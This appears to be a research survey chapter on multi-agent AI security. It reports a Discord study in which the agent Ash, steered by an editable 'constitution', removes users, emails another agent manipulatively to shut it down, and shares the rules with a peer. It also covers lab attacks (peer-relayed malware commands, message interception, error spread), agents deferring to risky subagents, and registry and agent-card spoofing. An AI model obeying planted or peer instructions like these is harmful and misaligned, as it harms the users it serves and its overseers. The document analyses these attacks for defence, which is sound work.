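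The edits created "holidays" on which agents had to behave in special ways. One merely had Ash address certain users in pirate jargon or in the style of a film trailer. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Another holiday let agents send professional emails on request without asking permission. Negev also planted a table of banned members, with alleged reasons such as violence or privacy violations.

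Ash refused about half the time when Negev reminded it of a holiday and asked it to act accordingly. Negev then reworded the rule, sometimes using Ash's stated reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Refusing half the time gives little protection against someone who can keep trying freely. If each attempt independently had an even chance of failing, five attempts in a row would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. Negev's attempts were not independent, and learning from each refusal presumably improved the odds of success.

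Ash complied and removed people from the server, including Shapira. Ash also sent Flux manipulative emails, six according to the log's heading, to get it to shut down. The study describes this as an attempt and does not report that Flux obeyed.

Ash also sent Jarvis the link to the constitution and explained what it meant. Other agents had asked about the document, but Negev had not told Ash to share it, and the document contained no instruction to do so. Shapira and colleagues see this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent. That describes the danger fairly, though they do not report that Jarvis followed any of the rules. If Jarvis had adopted the document as Ash did, Negev could have changed both agents' instructions with a single edit.

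Each agent in the study had its own machine. Where agents share a gateway, a deceived agent may be able to reach the others even more easily. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that, by default, an unsandboxed agent with tools can read the other agents' conversations and send them messages.

In the constitution case, Ash agreed to one version of a text and then followed whatever it said later. Even a perfect identity check would not have caught this, because Negev did not impersonate anyone and the link led to the right page. The takeover by the false "Chris" was a different fault, in which Ash attached the owner's name to the wrong account. Developers run a risk similar to the one in the constitution case when their projects automatically accept the newest version of a package.

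A simple remedy would be for the agent to keep its own copy of the approved text and ask its owner before accepting any change. It would also help if only the owner could add a rulebook to the agent's memory, but that works only if the agent can identify its owner.

### How far a stored user ID would help

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed user ID next to the owner's name in the agent's instructions. Ash could then have checked the ID in any Discord channel, including an empty one. This would probably have stopped the takeover, since Ash compared IDs correctly when it had both.

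But the model would still have to apply the rule every time, and in this setup the agent could edit the file containing it. Anyone who persuaded the agent to change the ID would become its owner. OpenClaw recommends deciding who may talk to an agent before a message reaches the model, and designing the rest of the system on the assumption that people can manipulate the model. By default, a stranger who sends a direct message receives a short pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a channel plugin similarly accepts messages only from approved IDs and silently drops the rest.

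Ash's mistake can also occur in ordinary code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 could check display names instead of user IDs against the list of permitted Discord users. An attacker could get in by taking a name on the list. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Discord allowFrom slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026) had described a related fault in March, in which OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could match.

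OpenClaw needed separate fixes for other chat services. Telegram users can claim usernames that others have given up, and VulnCheck's *Identity Spoofing via Mutable Username in Telegram Allowlist Authorization* reports that OpenClaw's allowlist accepted usernames before version 2026.2.14. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes the display-name fault on Slack, which was fixed in version 2026.5.3. By September, OpenClaw's *Discord access control* listed name matching as off by default and recommended stable IDs.

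Checking a fixed ID can also fail if the ID belongs to a conversation instead of a sender. OpenClaw has a list of senders who may give an agent commands, but OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) reports that the check also accepted a conversation's ID. If the operator had listed a channel's ID, people in that channel could gain the right to command the agent.

Even a correct user ID identifies an account, not the person using it. A researcher named Gabriele tested this by emailing the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He said an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts, and asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy". Both agents correctly refused, since the story was false. But they then checked the story by asking Andy's Discord account, and accepted the reply that he was still himself as proof, even though a thief in control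 of the account could have written the same thing.

The agents also cited each other's conclusion as confirmation, although both relied on the same Discord ID. Gabriele offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, but they rejected both. Doug said that accepting methods Gabriele controlled would let him decide what counted as proof. This reasoning is sound against an impostor, but it would leave an owner who had lost his account with no way to prove his identity. To avoid that, the owner and agent would need to agree in advance on a second means of contact outside Discord.

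A Discord ID also can't identify the sender of an email, and some services may offer no fixed identifier. An agent that works across several services would need a way for its owner to prove their identity on all of them, perhaps with a cryptographic key, which some proposals for naming agents use.

### Attacks that failed, and objections to the study

The agents resisted several attacks. A researcher named Sam asked one of them to publish a fake system update on Moltbook, with encoded instructions for any agent reading it to send out its identifier and spread false news. The agent decoded the text and refused to publish it. It also refused when Sam put the instructions in an image, and more than 14 variations of a message with fake authority tags failed. Ash refused to forge an email sender's address for Shapira, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails without going through the mail program.

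These requests looked harmful no matter who made them. But an owner may legitimately ask an agent to shut down or delete its files, so the right response in the takeover depended on who was asking. The refusals are good evidence that the agents could recognise some harmful content, but little evidence of whether they could recognise their owner.

Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the two agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that this looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. The researchers found no entry about this in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have lost the lesson when the conversation ended, as Ash lost its suspicion.

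In his talk *State of the Claw*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, objects to tests like this one that ignore the recommended setup or deliberately widen an agent's privileges, and argues that researchers should disclose the configuration they used. A published summary of the talk does not mention the study by name. The setup section of the study's first version disclosed the unrestricted access, but only a later web version adds that the researchers had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations.

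OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website, attributes more direct criticism to Steinberger and a fellow maintainer named Vignesh. They reportedly said that the study tested a personal assistant as if it were a public bot, did not compare it with similar products, and created the exposure itself by connecting the agents to Moltbook. This account is second-hand, and the source is weak. Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* noted that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed, and no independent team appears to have published a replication.

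The takeover, the false alarm and the constitution attack all succeeded against Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. "Agents of Chaos" does not report the same attacks on Doug or Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so it cannot show whether that model would have done better.

The objection about the setup limits how far the study's findings apply to OpenClaw when people use it as its makers intend. Someone who lets no one else write to their agent would not have been open to this takeover. But the later advisories show that the display-name fault also existed outside the study. An operator who had followed the advice and restricted access to a few trusted people could still have let in a stranger if the list identified those people by name.

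## Agents that obey other agents: laboratory measurements

The Discord study does not report that any other agent obeyed Ash after strangers had manipulated Ash. Other researchers have measured that step in the laboratory by building a small group of agents, having one send another a bad instruction, and counting how often the receiver complies. In most of these tests, nobody steals a credential or fakes a name. The receiving agent correctly identifies the sender, and the failure occurs when it follows the instruction.

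### One command by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 language models install malware on a test machine. The models were current in July 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each ran an agent that could execute any command open to an ordinary user of the machine. The malicious instructions reached it by three routes:

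- A person typed them in. This worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4 per cent).
- The agent came across them in a document, hidden from human readers, while looking up the answer to an ordinary question. This worked on 15 models (83.3 per cent).
- A second agent read them in such a document and, having no way to run commands itself, asked the first agent to do it. This worked on all 18.

Some later work cites lower figures of 41.2, 52.9 and 82.4 per cent for the same study. These match 7, 9 and 14 models out of 17, so they probably come from an earlier round of tests with one fewer model.

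The percentages are shares of models found vulnerable. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings, each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if the malware ran even once. This rule favors the attacker, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between attacks through a document and attacks through another agent. The most effective single wording worked on 14 models through a document and on all 18 through another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the instructions in a document but carried them out when they came from another agent.

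Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it changed more than the sender. On the first two routes, the command came with a pressing message that told the model to set its caution aside. The peer agent passed on only the command, and the receiving agent's sole job was to run what its peer asked. A model that refused the command when it came with the pressing message may have run it without that message, whoever sent it. Separating the two explanations would require a person to send the same bare command to the same agent.

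A follow-up with three of the models also suggests that what an agent is able to do matters at least as much as who is asking. When the agent's only tool was a utility for testing network connections, the attack still worked when it came from a person or a document. It failed when it came from a peer, because the agent took the network address from the request and ignored the rest. With a file-search tool that can also start other programs, the peer's request succeeded again on all three models. Lupinacci and colleagues describe the flaw as "capability implies permission".

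*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tests trust more directly. It set a trust value between agents at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured over-exposure, which is how often an agent gave away more than it should. Across 1,488 chains of interaction, the rate rose steadily with the trust value, and in one scene it went from 0.1 to 0.7 to 1.0. Careless disclosure is a milder failure than running malware, but the result shows that the level of trust alone can change what an agent does.

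### Altering messages in transit

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked the communication between agents without compromising any of the agents themselves, a method they call an Agent-in-the-Middle attack. The attacker is a language model outside the group that intercepts messages addressed to one victim agent and sends the victim new instructions. After each exchange, it assesses how close the last instructions came to achieving its goal and writes better ones. It can't alter any agent directly and has no information about how the group is organised.

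They tried it on four arrangements of agents running GPT-4o:

- a chain of three, each passing its work to the next
- a tree of six, in which two pairs each report to a parent and the parents settle the answer
- a fully connected group of three, with a separate model as judge
- a group of four whose links changed at random before each task, also with a judge

The attacker had one of three aims: to make the group answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, add to a piece of code an unrequested function that scans file names, or refuse the task. The ranges below are success rates across the question sets for groups built with the AutoGen toolkit.

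| Attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exam answers | 88–93% | 41–45% | 44–51% | 41–52% |
| Extra function in code | 95–97% | 90–91% | 92–96% | 77–83% |
| Refusal of the task | 86–96% | 74–94% | 87–95% | 66–89% |

(He and colleagues also tested a second toolkit, Camel, but their tables disagree about which of its results belong to the tree and which to the fully connected group.)

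The chain did worst on exam answers, because each agent after the victim received only the victim's version. In the other arrangements, honest agents could discuss the answer and object to a wrong one. They objected much less to the extra function, which did not interfere with the code they had been asked to write.

Even the resistance on exam answers depended on whose messages the attacker intercepted. In the fully connected group, the attack's success rate on biology questions rose from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent when the target was the last speaker instead of the second. In the tree, it rose from 40.7 to 67.4 per cent when the target was a parent instead of one of the agents below. An arrangement that looks robust may have a vulnerable position that wasn't tested.

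He and colleagues then attacked two existing systems that imitate a software company, with agents in the roles of managers and engineers. MetaGPT passes work down a chain without checks, and the attack succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of cases, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, attacks through the chief executive or product officer never succeeded, while attacks through the technology officer or programmer succeeded 45 to 69 per cent of the time. ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, so the first two roles could not pass on anything about the code. This restriction on what agents may say to one another produced the strongest resistance in the study.

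### What signatures stop

Signing would defeat this attack. If each agent signed its messages, a program in front of the victim could check the signatures and discard any altered message before the model read it. The signature should cover the recipient, the task and a serial number as well as the text, or the attacker could resend an old but genuine instruction at a damaging moment. Messages can still go missing, because the program discards altered ones and an attacker who controls the channel can withhold others. The group has to notice when a message is missing and stop.

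*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) reports that exchanges between agents often lack rigorous authentication and integrity checks, and that agents typically communicate through function calls or between processes. When all the agents run on one machine, an attacker who can rewrite their messages has probably already broken into it and may be able to reach the signing keys too. Signing messages therefore helps most when the agents run on different servers or belong to different firms.

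Signatures don't help when the sender itself is compromised, as in the travel example, where planted text in the airline's reply misleads the orchestrator. The peer requests in *The Dark Side of LLMs* also came from compromised senders, so signatures would not have changed the result of 18 out of 18.

Filters can also miss such messages. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections passed from agent to agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time, and notes that a filter at the edge of the system never inspects them because they travel inside it. After an attack, a signature still shows investigators which agent's key to revoke. To limit the damage beforehand, the system has to restrict what each agent may order, even when its signature is valid.

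### How far one bad message spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, placed a single error in a group of five agents and tracked it from round to round. They counted an agent as having adopted the error if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the error only to reject it. The error in this test was a neutral codeword, so the agents had little reason to object.

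They fitted a simple model to the results. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the error in a given round. An agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. Each colleague j that sends messages to agent i passes the error on with probability β if j holds it. The probability in the next round is then

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product runs over all the colleagues whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already had the error and kept it, and the second is the chance that it had not and caught it from at least one colleague.

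| Shape of the group | Final share of agents holding the error | β | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (all messages pass through a hub) | 100% | 0.67 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected | 98.2% | 0.37 | 0.025 |
| Chain of layers | 92.0% | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Layers with sideways links | 82.3% | 0.85 | 0.020 |

The last column is the most worrying, because agents that adopted the error almost never gave it up. The error reached nearly every agent in the fully connected group, even though each message was least persuasive there. An agent that hears the codeword from one colleague adopts it with probability 0.37, but if all four colleagues repeat it, the probability is 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 0.84.

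Xie and colleagues derive a warning test from the model. An error tends to grow at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. In a fully connected group of five, ρ is 4, so βρ is 1.48, far above the fitted δ. In a one-way chain, however, ρ is zero, so the test would give no warning even though an error can travel from one end to the other.

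The fully connected group was among the most resistant in He and colleagues' exam test but among the least resistant here. This is probably because extra links carry objections as well as errors, and an agent can object to a wrong exam answer but hardly to a codeword. So the shape of a network has no fixed effect on its safety, except perhaps that corruption of a hub is always damaging. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents have to choose a tool for sending an urgent text message. Most of them lean towards the obvious one, but a malicious agent argues that it is a decoy, and the hub is the first honest agent it persuades.

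Agents can also pass harmful goals to each other through shared files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) planted a harmful goal in three files and recorded which agents read what over 12 runs, with models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. An agent's position in the network determined when it encountered the goal, but agents that encountered it adopted it at similar rates regardless of position. In one run, the first agent to read a planted file was unaffected, but the file stayed in the workflow, three more agents read it, and at least one of them adopted the goal from it. Checking whether the first reader behaved normally would have missed this.

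According to *Mind Viruses* (2026), an idea that passes on at each contact with probability p tends to keep spreading if agents meet more than 1/p others. This rule of thumb matches the arithmetic of the npm worms. If p is 16 per cent, for example, each agent has to meet more than six others. The probability has to be measured at each hop, because agents reword what they pass on and the new version may be less likely to spread.

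### Why agreement can mislead

Taking a majority vote among several agents can guard against one bad peer, but not against an error they all share. If five agents each get a price wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, and all five are wrong together once in 100,000 cases. If they all read the same price feed and the feed is wrong 10 per cent of the time, all five are wrong together in one case in ten. An orchestrator that receives five matching answers cannot tell from them whether the agents' errors are independent.

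Sharing a credential has a similar effect. If three of the five agents use one service account, anyone who steals its key can sign messages as all three and control a majority. The three signatures prove that one key signed three messages, but not that three agents reached the same view. Doug and Mira made a related mistake in the Discord study when they cited each other as confirmation.

In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list shared models, prompts and retrieved documents among the causes of such false agreement. They add that agents can also coordinate through messages that look harmless. They cite a classical result that guarantees a correct group decision only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two malicious agents but not three. Anyone who can add agents to the group,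 or make one agent appear as several, can change the proportion of faulty members.

Majorities are also vulnerable to carefully written replies. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) study systems in which a manager gives the same subtask to several agents and combines their answers, for instance by having a model summarise them. The attacker controls some of the agents, tests draft answers on its own copy of the system and improves them until the manager's conclusion changes. The attack's success rate reached 100 per cent against existing ways of combining answers.

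The defence converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the answer closest to a sufficiently large set of the others. It withstood every attack tested, including ones designed against it. But it assumes that most of the agents are honest and that honest answers resemble one another more than they resemble the attacker's. If a poisoned document misleads the majority, the defence will pick a poisoned answer, because most of the other answers will resemble it.

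It would be better to count the sources of a claim than the agents repeating it. Xie and colleagues built a layer that traces each claim in the messages back through the agents that repeated it, and intervenes when an error starts to spread. This prevented the error from taking over in at least 89 per cent of runs. This kind of tracing can show that four agents got a claim from a fifth, but it would be harder to use it to show that five websites copied the claim from a sixth.

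### Have newer models become more careful?

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustFork, the largest test on 2026 models. An orchestrator works with four subagents, three that serve the user and one that has a harmful or careless goal. The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent, such as its model or whether it is from the orchestrator's own model family, and in some tasks the label is false. The orchestrators included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

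In one run, the user asked for more disk space, and an installed cleaning tool would have deleted every cache folder. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent falsely labelled as belonging to its own family, while the subagent that did belong to that family only inspected the tool. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion.

Even when another subagent had contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator acted on the risky response in an average of 72 per cent of cases, with rates from 48 to 100 per cent across 16 combinations of orchestrator and surrounding software. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. When it consulted all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25 per cent. Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most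 consistently.

The 72 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because outright contradiction was rare. Only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs, under 3 per cent, ended with the risky subagent keeping its influence despite contradiction, so some of the rates for single systems may rest on few cases. Acting on a risky response didn't always lead to harm, and the systems with the highest rates tended to do the least damage.

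These studies don't show a trend over time, because none of them ran the same test on models from before and after 2025. The nearest comparison within TrustFork is between GLM-4.7, from 2025, and GLM-5.2, from 2026. The newer model did better in one software environment (77 per cent against the older model's 86) and worse in another (67 against 58), but it also cost more, so age isn't the only difference between them.

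Reported figures are lower for instructions hidden in documents and other outside material. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking agents under controlled conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have followed such instructions in 9.5 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 56.3 per cent. The 83.3 per cent figure from 2025 is the share of models that failed at least once in up to 18 attempts, so it is not directly comparable with these rates. A model that fails 9.5 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, has about an 83 per cent chance of failing at least once in 18 attempts, and would very likely count as vulnerable by the 2025 rule.

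The same work found that Claude's resistance in legal tasks fell sharply when the malicious instruction looked like an ordinary step in the workflow. Requests from other agents usually look like that, so progress against crude injections may not carry over to malicious requests from peers. Attackers also get better models, and He et al. found that a stronger model made the group harder to mislead when its own agents used it but easier to mislead when the attacker did. On the available evidence, 2026 models still often defer to bad peers, and nobody has shown that they do so less than earlier models.

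### Laboratory groups and deployed ones

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that test the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them the member agents stay the same, and in the other two an agent can create new agents only within limits and under a single administrator. Ten of the 44 works use games of deception or negotiation, and many others use artificial tasks with roles assigned in advance. The travel assistant, by contrast, might deal with another firm's search agent that it found that morning.

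The tests also seldom show that a failure depends on agents interacting. Yang and colleagues found 21 works in which the researchers could have checked whether a single agent would fail in the same way, but the researchers did so in only six. Thirteen works report their own "attack success rate", but some count agents, some messages and some whole runs. Rates from different works therefore can't be ranked against each other, including the 31, 72 and 100 per cent reported above.

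The set-ups differ a good deal in realism. Lupinacci and colleagues gave their agents free use of the command line and only a minimal instruction to work securely, which makes it easy for attacks to succeed, though they note that several production systems do grant such access. The exam questions in He and colleagues' tests have no counterpart in most businesses. TrustFork is more realistic because it tested agent software that people use, including OpenClaw, and the researchers could verify the harm in the files afterwards. But every task included one subagent deliberately given a bad goal, so the results measure the chance of failure when a bad peer is present but don't show how often bad peers occur.

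Yang and colleagues caution that a weakness found in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems. A company might require a person to approve payments, which would stop many of these attacks at the last step. But it might also let agents keep shared memory and permissions for months, which would give one bad message far longer to spread than it has in a test of a few rounds. Most of the tests also begin with every member already admitted and trusted, so they don't measure how easily an impostor could join.

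## One agent posing as another: agent registries and signed agent descriptions

An impostor has a good chance of joining a group of agents when an orchestrator needs a helper it has never used before. If the travel assistant needs a flight-search agent from another firm, it has little information about each candidate except what the candidate's operator has written.

### How an orchestrator picks a helper

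In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange messages, this description is called an agent card. Google published A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

The operator puts the card at a fixed place on its own website, where any program can fetch it. Orchestrators can also get cards from a registry. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must contain a name, a description, a version number, the address for requests and a list of skills, each with a description and tags. The orchestrator's language model reads these fields and chooses the agent that seems to suit the task, but none of them proves that the others are true.

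Suppose the assistant is meant to use Farefinder, a hypothetical but legitimate flight-search agent. An attacker could register an agent called "Fare Finder" or "Flightfinder" and wait for the assistant to choose it by mistake. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an orchestrator may treat a synonymous name as equivalent to the original, or even as better. People fall for misspelt web addresses in a similar way, but a language model also matches names by meaning, so the false name needn't look like the real one.

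The attacker could also copy Farefinder's card and change only the address, as in the fake registration that Sotiropoulos describes. Or he could break into the registry and change the address in Farefinder's own entry. The assistant then has good reason to choose the name Farefinder, but it sends the woman's travel plans to the attacker, whose agent can return real fares along with one from a fraudulent seller.

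### The fifty-agent account

Articles about agent security often illustrate this danger with the collapse of a machine-learning system run by fifty agents. As the story goes, a configuration error compromised one agent, which then posed as the service that deploys new models. Other agents deployed corrupted models, the monitoring agent could not tell legitimate traffic from malicious traffic, and the whole system went down within six minutes.

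The story appears to go back to Akshay Mittal, a doctoral researcher at the University of the Cumberlands, who told it in InfoWorld's *Why your AI agents need a trust layer before it's too late* and in a webinar. In the webinar slides, *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Mittal (2026) calls it "a real production failure" but names no organisation and gives only the day of the week. On a later slide, Mittal attributes the same collapse to "our research". Mittal also presents "real production metrics from our research environment", a cluster of three machines with more than 50 registered agents. The fifty agents in the story may therefore have been Mittal's own research system, but this is a guess based on the matching numbers.

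Retellings have left out these uncertainties. Okoone's *Agentic AI systems inherently lack trust mechanisms* presents the collapse as fact and says the rogue agent posed as "our model deployment service", so a reader could think the incident happened at Okoone. These retellings add no evidence. The account is best treated as an illustration, because neither the system nor the date can be verified, and the slides do not explain how a configuration error led one agent to pose as another or where the corrupted models came from.

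Even as an illustration, Mittal's example doesn't really show agents choosing from a registry, because the fifty agents had hard-coded addresses for one another and didn't have to look for a helper. They failed because they did not check who was sending them instructions. If each agent had held its own certificate and the others had checked it, they could have detected that the order to deploy came from the wrong agent. But if the error had struck the real deployment service, its certificate would have been valid and the corrupted models would have been deployed anyway.

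### The Agent Name Service, step by step

Mittal offers the story as an argument for the Agent Name Service (ANS), which he compares to DNS, the internet's address book for domain names. His is one version of a design that *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) had proposed as a universal directory of agents. The version now gaining support is a revision by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. In their April draft, Farefinder would go through these steps:

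1. Farefinder's operator applies to a registration authority with a domain name, a version number and at least one address that takes requests. The authority sets a challenge, such as publishing a given value in the domain's DNS records, which only someone who controls the domain can meet.
2. The agent gets two certificates. A public certificate authority issues one for the domain, as it would for any website. A private one issues the other, the identity certificate, for a name that combines the domain with the version number. Any change to the agent's software requires a new version, a new registration and a new identity certificate.
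3. The authority enters the registration in a public log. Anyone can check that an entry is in the log and that nobody has removed or rewritten earlier ones.
4. Independent directories read the log and build searchable lists of agents. The travel assistant finds Farefinder in one of them, or through DNS records in the format of DNS-AID, a companion project that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in May.
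5. Before it relies on Farefinder, the assistant checks the certificates. For riskier transactions it can also check them against the domain's DNS records and the log.
6. At each renewal and each new version, the authority repeats the domain test. If a different operator registers an agent on the same domain, the authority must revoke the old registration.

The designs differ most in how they establish what an agent can do. According to *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025), the registration authority in the original design validates an agent's capabilities as well as its identity before the agent gets a certificate. Mittal adds zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that an agent holds a secret without revealing it. For example, an agent could prove that it has the access needed to retrain a model without showing anyone the database password. The proof would not show that the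 agent retrains models well or honestly.

Courtney and colleagues ask for less. If the operator submits a description of the agent, the authority logs a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. A client can then tell whether the description has changed since registration, but not whether it was true. Operators can add outside evidence, such as a security audit, though the draft does not require any.

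### Who uses it

ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026. GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) says the specification now consists of seven documents and eleven organisations support it. The supporters include Cloudflare, Salesforce and the certificate company DigiCert, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. The agent directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can now check an agent's ANS identity.

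The number of supporters, eleven, is not a measure of how many agents check one another this way, and platforms have to add the check themselves. The drafts sent to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's standards body, have no formal standing there. GoDaddy, the largest seller of domain names, stands to gain from a system that gives every agent a domain. Its staff hold three of the five seats on the first steering committee, but an election is due within a year, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

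Many organisations would first have to give their agents identities of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, cites a finding that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys.

### Signed agent cards

A2A uses a signature on the card to detect altered descriptions. Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how to make one, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. The operator's software first puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then signs that text and adds the key's name and an address where clients can fetch the public key. A client puts the card into the same form, fetches the key and checks the signature.

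If an attacker replaces the address on Farefinder's signed card with his own, the signature no longer matches. If he leaves the card unchanged, the signature still matches, but the address leads to the real Farefinder, so he gains nothing.

An attacker can easily get around signatures on agent cards in two ways. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, reports that operators may sign their cards and that clients should verify signatures "when present". The attacker can therefore alter a card and delete its signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will accept it. The attacker can also sign the altered card with their own key and have the card point to that key. The check then succeeds because the client verifies the signature with the attacker's key.

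The guide therefore says that clients need a policy on which signers to accept. The travel assistant could require a signature and accept only keys from Farefinder's domain, but then it must learn that domain from a source other than the card. Otsuka and colleagues criticize A2A more broadly, arguing that its signatures protect only integrity and leave identity to other protocols.

### Both remedies against four faults

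The table compares the two remedies when clients carry out all the available checks. Its verdicts follow from the designs, not from experiments.

| Fault | Agent Name Service | Signed A2A card |
|---|---|---|
| Copied name | Stops an impostor from using the real domain, but not a similar one | Exposes an altered copy if the client knows whose key to expect |
| Stolen agent key | Does not stop it until somebody revokes the certificate | Does not stop it |
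| Dishonest but properly registered agent | Does not stop it, but records which domain the agent belongs to | Does not stop it |
| Compromised registry | Exposes a false address in a directory; makes a false registration easier to notice | Exposes an altered card, but not a missing or outdated one |

The protection against copied names is weaker than it looks. Courtney and colleagues open with an example in which a payment agent receives an instruction to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. The payment agent cannot tell the attacker's domain from the supplier's, because the usual kind of certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain.

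But basic ANS registration also proves only that the registrant controls a domain. The attacker controls the similar domain, so he could pass the challenge, receive both certificates and appear in the log. His agent could even use the supplier's display name, because that name isn't part of the agent's identifier. An operator can add stronger proof, such as a certificate that names the organisation or a Legal Entity Identifier (an international code for companies), but neither is compulsory. The payment agent is safe if it already has the supplier's domain from a signed contract, or if it insists on proof of the organisation's identity.

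This makes GoDaddy's own registry somewhat misleading. GoDaddy gives every agent registered there an "ANS-verified" badge, which it says helps users tell vetted agents from potentially malicious ones. Only agents with extended verification have had their organisation checked. For the others, the badge confirms only a domain, so an orchestrator that favours agents with badges could choose the impostor. In the TrustFork tests, false labels changed which agent's answer orchestrators used.

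A stolen key defeats ANS more completely. It's FOSS lists what a receiving system can check: that the agent's registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the agent holds the matching key. A thief with a copy of Farefinder's identity key passes all three checks. No new entry appears in the log, because the thief hasn't registered anything. Replacing keys often would shorten the time he has, but Mittal's version replaces them every 90 days, which could still leave him most of three months. Under the April draft, each software release needs a new identity certificate, but the stolen key becomes useless only when clients stop accepting the old version.

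A card's signature does not help if a thief has the key or token Farefinder uses to make its calls, because the card has not changed. A thief who has the key that signs the cards can produce false ones that verify. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes servers that sign the cards they publish and re-sign a card whenever the program alters it for a particular request. An intruder who controls such a server could probably get it to sign a false card without taking the key.

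Neither registries nor signed descriptions stop a dishonest agent whose registration and signature are genuine. Budzyn and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which an attacker offers a useful agent, waits until people have approved it and then changes what it does. They advise approving one exact version, examining each new version before accepting it and monitoring the agent's behaviour continuously. A company can easily enforce an exact version of software it runs itself, but with another firm's agent it sees the card and the replies, not the model that produces them.

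Courtney and colleagues also raise this problem, using the example of a supplier that passes an audit and then quietly changes its model. Their design requires a new registration when software changes, but it relies on operators to comply. Its monitoring service checks an agent's DNS records and published description against the log, but does not check the running software. Separate services would score agents' conduct using completed transactions and disputes. Scores build up by domain, so a fraudster could earn a good score on small, honest jobs before cheating on a large payment. Investigators could still use the log to identify which domain to pursue.

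The harm a compromised registry can do depends on which part the attacker controls. In a directory that only lists agents, the attacker can attach his own address to Farefinder's name. An assistant can detect this by looking for Farefinder's certificate at that address or by checking a signed card against a key it already trusts. These checks won't detect the attack if he removes Farefinder from the results, puts his own agent first or serves an old card whose signature is still valid. Comparing two independent directories would help detect removed or reordered results, and ANS allows for this because anyone can build a directory from the log.

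An attacker who controls the registration authority could issue himself an identity certificate in Farefinder's name. If clients require a log entry, he would have to record the certificate in a public log, where Farefinder's operator might notice it. But that could take hours, while the travel assistant makes payments within seconds. To receive requests meant for Farefinder, the attacker would also have to divert its traffic, because the authority does not control Farefinder's domain. The false certificate alone might be enough to make calls in Farefinder's name.

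The log also has a signing key. If an attacker steals it, Courtney and colleagues write, "every sealed record in the log becomes untrustworthy". This would be like the 2023 Microsoft key theft, except that the clients relying on the stolen key would belong to many different companies. Clients that keep earlier copies of the log could still detect some rewriting of its history, but a new client would have no earlier copy to compare.

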